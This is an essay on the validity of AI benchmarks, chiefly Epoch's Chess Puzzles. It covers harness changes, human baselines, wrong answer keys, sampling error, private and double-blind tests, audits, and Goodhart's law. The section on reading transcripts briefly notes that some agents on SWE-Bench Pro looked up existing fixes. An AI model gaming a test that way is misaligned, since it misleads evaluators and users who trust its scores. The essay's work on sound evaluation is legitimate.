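*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. It has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. But when a group counted only if the model got all four variants right on all four tries, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%.

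Part of that drop is arithmetic, since sixteen independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain groups. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception tasks. This breakdown is more useful than the overall average because a user who only needs help with text can worry less.

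The test overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Epoch similarly kept only moves that a simulated player had missed. The five models may also look worse than other models that were not used in the selection.

*Chess Puzzles* scores only the first move, so a model gets full credit even if it has misjudged what comes next. A model that narrows the choice to three moves, one of them correct, and then guesses will be right a third of the time. Evaluators could also ask for the opponent's best reply and the move after that, or have the model play on against Stockfish. If models often found the first move and then lost the advantage, their scores would overstate how well they plan. This check is easy in chess because an engine can mark every move. In most other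 subjects, people would have to mark the steps because there is nothing like Stockfish.

### The harness and the budget

Models sometimes failed the first version of *Chess Puzzles* for reasons unrelated to chess. The outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that several configurations of Claude often ran out of tokens before submitting a move. It also found that the token budget and the model used to read the answers had varied within a single recorded version of the test, so two scores listed under the same version might have come from different conditions.

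Epoch released version 2 on October 14, 2026, and re-ran every model it could. Each model now gets a million tokens per puzzle and a running count of how many remain. The harness prompts the model to continue if a response reaches the model's length limit, and to move immediately if the token budget runs out. The model submits its move through a tool, and a program compares it with the answer key, so no language model has to interpret the answer. Epoch stopped showing the old scores because they weren't exactly comparable with the new ones.

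Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can follow a required format, and allowing retries, so that a formatting failure doesn't look like a lack of ability. But a harness that helps models recover from mistakes suits only some purposes. A customer who wants to know whether a model can find a good move should prefer version 2. Someone who plans to run the model unattended may also want to know how often it needed this help, and Epoch records each forced answer.

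How testers score refusals also affects what a benchmark measures. Claude Fable 5 declined some prompts, which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and testers had to decide how to score these cases. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top if the replacement answers counted, and considerably lower if its refusals counted as failures. This hardly matters in the chess test, where content filters blocked 25 of the first 14,800 answers in version 2, or 0.17%.

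Since no single harness is right for every purpose, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test models with both the company's harness and a standard one, and publish both scores. This would double the cost of testing, but that seems worthwhile when the two scores can differ as much as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

### Five chess players

Epoch gave five people 20 randomly chosen puzzles each and asked them to work alone, without a chess engine or AI. Their ratings are from the US Chess Federation, except for one from Chess.com, which uses a different scale.

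| Rating | Correct | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 |
| 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 |
| 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | not reported |
| 2000 (Chess.com) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 |
| 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 |

The player rated 1700 has one puzzle fewer because Epoch accidentally showed that player the engine's answer to one.

Higher-rated players didn't always score higher. By the Elo formula, the player rated 2265 should take about 79% of the points in games against the one rated 2035, but solved five fewer puzzles. The sample is too small to tell whether the puzzles measure something other than playing strength. If both players had the same chance of solving each puzzle, a gap of five or more would occur about one time in seven. Among the four players with federation ratings, the correlation between rating and score is about 0.49. With four people, anything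 below 0.95 could be chance, so the result isn't evidence for or against the test's criterion validity. With 30 players, a correlation of 0.4 would be enough to show a link.

The human results are more useful as a guide to difficulty. A very strong player missed a quarter of the puzzles, so a model that scores 60% isn't failing at something easy. But comparing that 60% directly with the player's 75% would be unfair to the people, because the sample they were given happened to be harder than the full set. Models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on that sample, so a fair comparison would use the models' scores on it.

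The conditions also differed, because the players spent a few minutes on each puzzle while a model may write up to a million tokens, enough to fill several long books. The players should have had hours if the aim is to compare ability without a time limit. Minutes may be fair for comparing people and models as they usually work, but then evaluators should report the models' cost and time with their scores.

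### Wrong answers in the answer key

A model can also lose marks for a correct answer if the benchmark's answer key is wrong. On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a study of MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects. They ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions and looked for cases where the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the key was wrong in 63 of the 69 cases they examined, and that the models' shared answer was right in 61.

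This check takes little of the experts' time, because they have to examine only 69 questions rather than 5,406. It also misses many errors. If a model has memorised a wrong key, its answer will match the key and the question won't stand out. So the 63 errors, or 1.2% of the questions, are a minimum. Errors at that rate wouldn't matter when comparing a model at 60% with one at 75%, but they could decide the order of two models that both score above 90%.

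Harder tests can have far more errors, because fewer people are able to check them. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the total at 42% after people reviewed the flagged problems. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the list of changes in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

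The answer key for *Chess Puzzles* comes from an engine that plays far better than any person, so this kind of error is less likely. Epoch couldn't establish which version of Stockfish it had used because its records weren't good enough. This matters less because anyone with the positions can check whether a current engine chooses the same moves.

Reading transcripts can reveal more than wrong answer keys. Bean and colleagues suggest sorting a sample of failures by cause. If most failures on a planning test come from bad plans, that is evidence for the test's validity, whereas mostly misread instructions would be evidence against it. Evaluators also need to read successful transcripts, since some agents on SWE-Bench Pro looked up existing fixes. An automated reviewer can do the first pass, but someone then has to check its work.

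### How much could be luck?

With 100 puzzles, a score of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 370 puzzles. Running the same 100 puzzles many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which puzzles were chosen.

When two models take the same test, evaluators can compare them better by looking only at the puzzles where their results differ. If one model solves 45 puzzles, another solves 38, and 30 of these are solved by both, then the first solved 15 that the second missed, and the second solved 8 that the first missed. If the models were equally good, each of these 23 puzzles would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 8 would occur about 21% of the time. The first model's lead of 7 puzzles is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

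### Private questions

Epoch AI has made *Chess Puzzles* public, so anyone can check it, but any developer can also train on it. Its sister test, *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch won't name. Epoch also withholds the prompt, the examples and the models' transcripts. This makes the test hard for developers to prepare for, but it also keeps outsiders from finding errors in the answer key or seeing why a model failed. They have to trust Epoch, and even careful people can miss errors in a private test. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems.

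Keeping questions private is also hard, because the evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's computers. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

A pilot in August 2026 tried to remove this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google ran a model and the evaluators' questions together inside a sealed computing environment. Google couldn't see the questions, the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters, and each side could verify this with cryptographic checks. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety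 Institute and the auditing organisation AVERI.

The method keeps developers from seeing the exact questions, but they can still train on thousands of similar ones. It also doesn't show whether the questions are any good. A reasonable compromise is to publish some of the questions and explain how they were all made, keep the rest private, and let an auditor see everything.

### Outside audits

Generality Labs gave *Chess Puzzles* its "Verified" verdict despite the faults it found. Epoch says it already knew about some of them but not others. The most serious fault, the unfinished answers from Claude, affected some developers' models more than others, so fixing it could change a comparison between developers. The audit also led to documented versions and public code. But it was mainly about whether the test ran properly, so the "Verified" label doesn't mean that anyone has confirmed that the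 test measures planning.

Auditors can also check the scores that developers report for their own models. Epoch AI re-ran GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA questions, on models from 2023 to 2025 and found that its results mostly matched the developers' own. At least on that test, false reporting seems to have been a much smaller problem than faulty benchmarks have been elsewhere. Re-running a faulty test reproduces the misleading score, so someone also has to examine the questions.

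Auditing a benchmark by hand is expensive. OpenAI needed more than 800 reviews by engineers to audit about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified. It later used AI agents under human supervision for part of its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, and this approach should make audits cheaper.

Evaluators' independence is a matter of degree. ARC Prize has an outside academic panel that audits how it verifies scores, but five AI laboratories sponsored its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI supported the FrontierMath benchmark. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that auditors take money from companies, governments and other donors, so that no single funder can threaten their survival.

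Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each leaderboard would publish its audit results, any requirements the tests assume but don't state, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner part of the test. The second score is the most practical of these. A buyer who sees two models swap places when the broken tasks are left out knows not to rely on the difference between them.

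### What would a claim about reasoning still need?

The checks so far could show that a model finds difficult chess moves in new positions, that its answers don't depend on the harness, and that the scoring is sound. A specialised chess program could pass all of them, so they couldn't establish that *Chess Puzzles* measures planning or spatial reasoning, which Epoch itself calls only plausible.

To check whether a chess benchmark measures reasoning, evaluators would first need to specify what else a good reasoner should be able to do. Models with high chess scores should also do well on logic puzzles and unfamiliar planning problems, even when compared only with models of a similar age and size. Chess scores should be less closely related to scores on a test of pure chess knowledge, such as naming openings. If they were more closely related to chess knowledge, the benchmark would mainly measure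 how much chess a model had studied.

*Mystery Game Puzzles* could help evaluators interpret gains on chess puzzles. If a new model gained 20 points on the chess puzzles and nothing on the secret game, chess training would be the most likely explanation. Similar gains on both would suggest a more general improvement. But readers who don't know the game can't judge how different it is from chess, so the evidence is much more useful to Epoch than to anyone else.

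Evaluators could also vary how much a model reasons while keeping everything else the same. If chess scores depend on reasoning, they should rise with the reasoning budget, and so should scores on the other tasks in the network. Even then, Freiesleben's method would average chess scores with scores on sequences, syllogisms and other tasks, and the low correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning in adults suggests giving chess a small weight.

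### When the checks become targets

Goodhart's law applies to checks as well as to scores. Once developers know that evaluators will turn the chessboard around, they can add millions of turned positions to their training data. A model that passes may then be better at chess, or it may just have learned one more kind of familiar position. Bean and colleagues point out that this can happen without bad faith. When a whole field works to improve its results on one test, it keeps the methods that suit that test. Evaluators can make checks harder to train for by choosing some of them only after a model is finished, but then they can't compare it with older models on exactly the same terms.

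A longer list of checks can't establish complete generality either. A big enough table of stored answers, like the one Chollet imagined, could pass any finite set of tasks. Random sampling supports conclusions about untested tasks. If a model gets 100 out of 100 randomly drawn tasks right, its failure rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 3%. But this works only for a range of tasks defined well enough to sample from, and nobody has a list of everything a general intelligence should be able to do. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) recommends asking how generally and reliably a model performs instead of whether it is "intelligent". Evaluators can answer that question for a stated range of tasks, such as tax returns of a certain kind, and widen the range as they test more.
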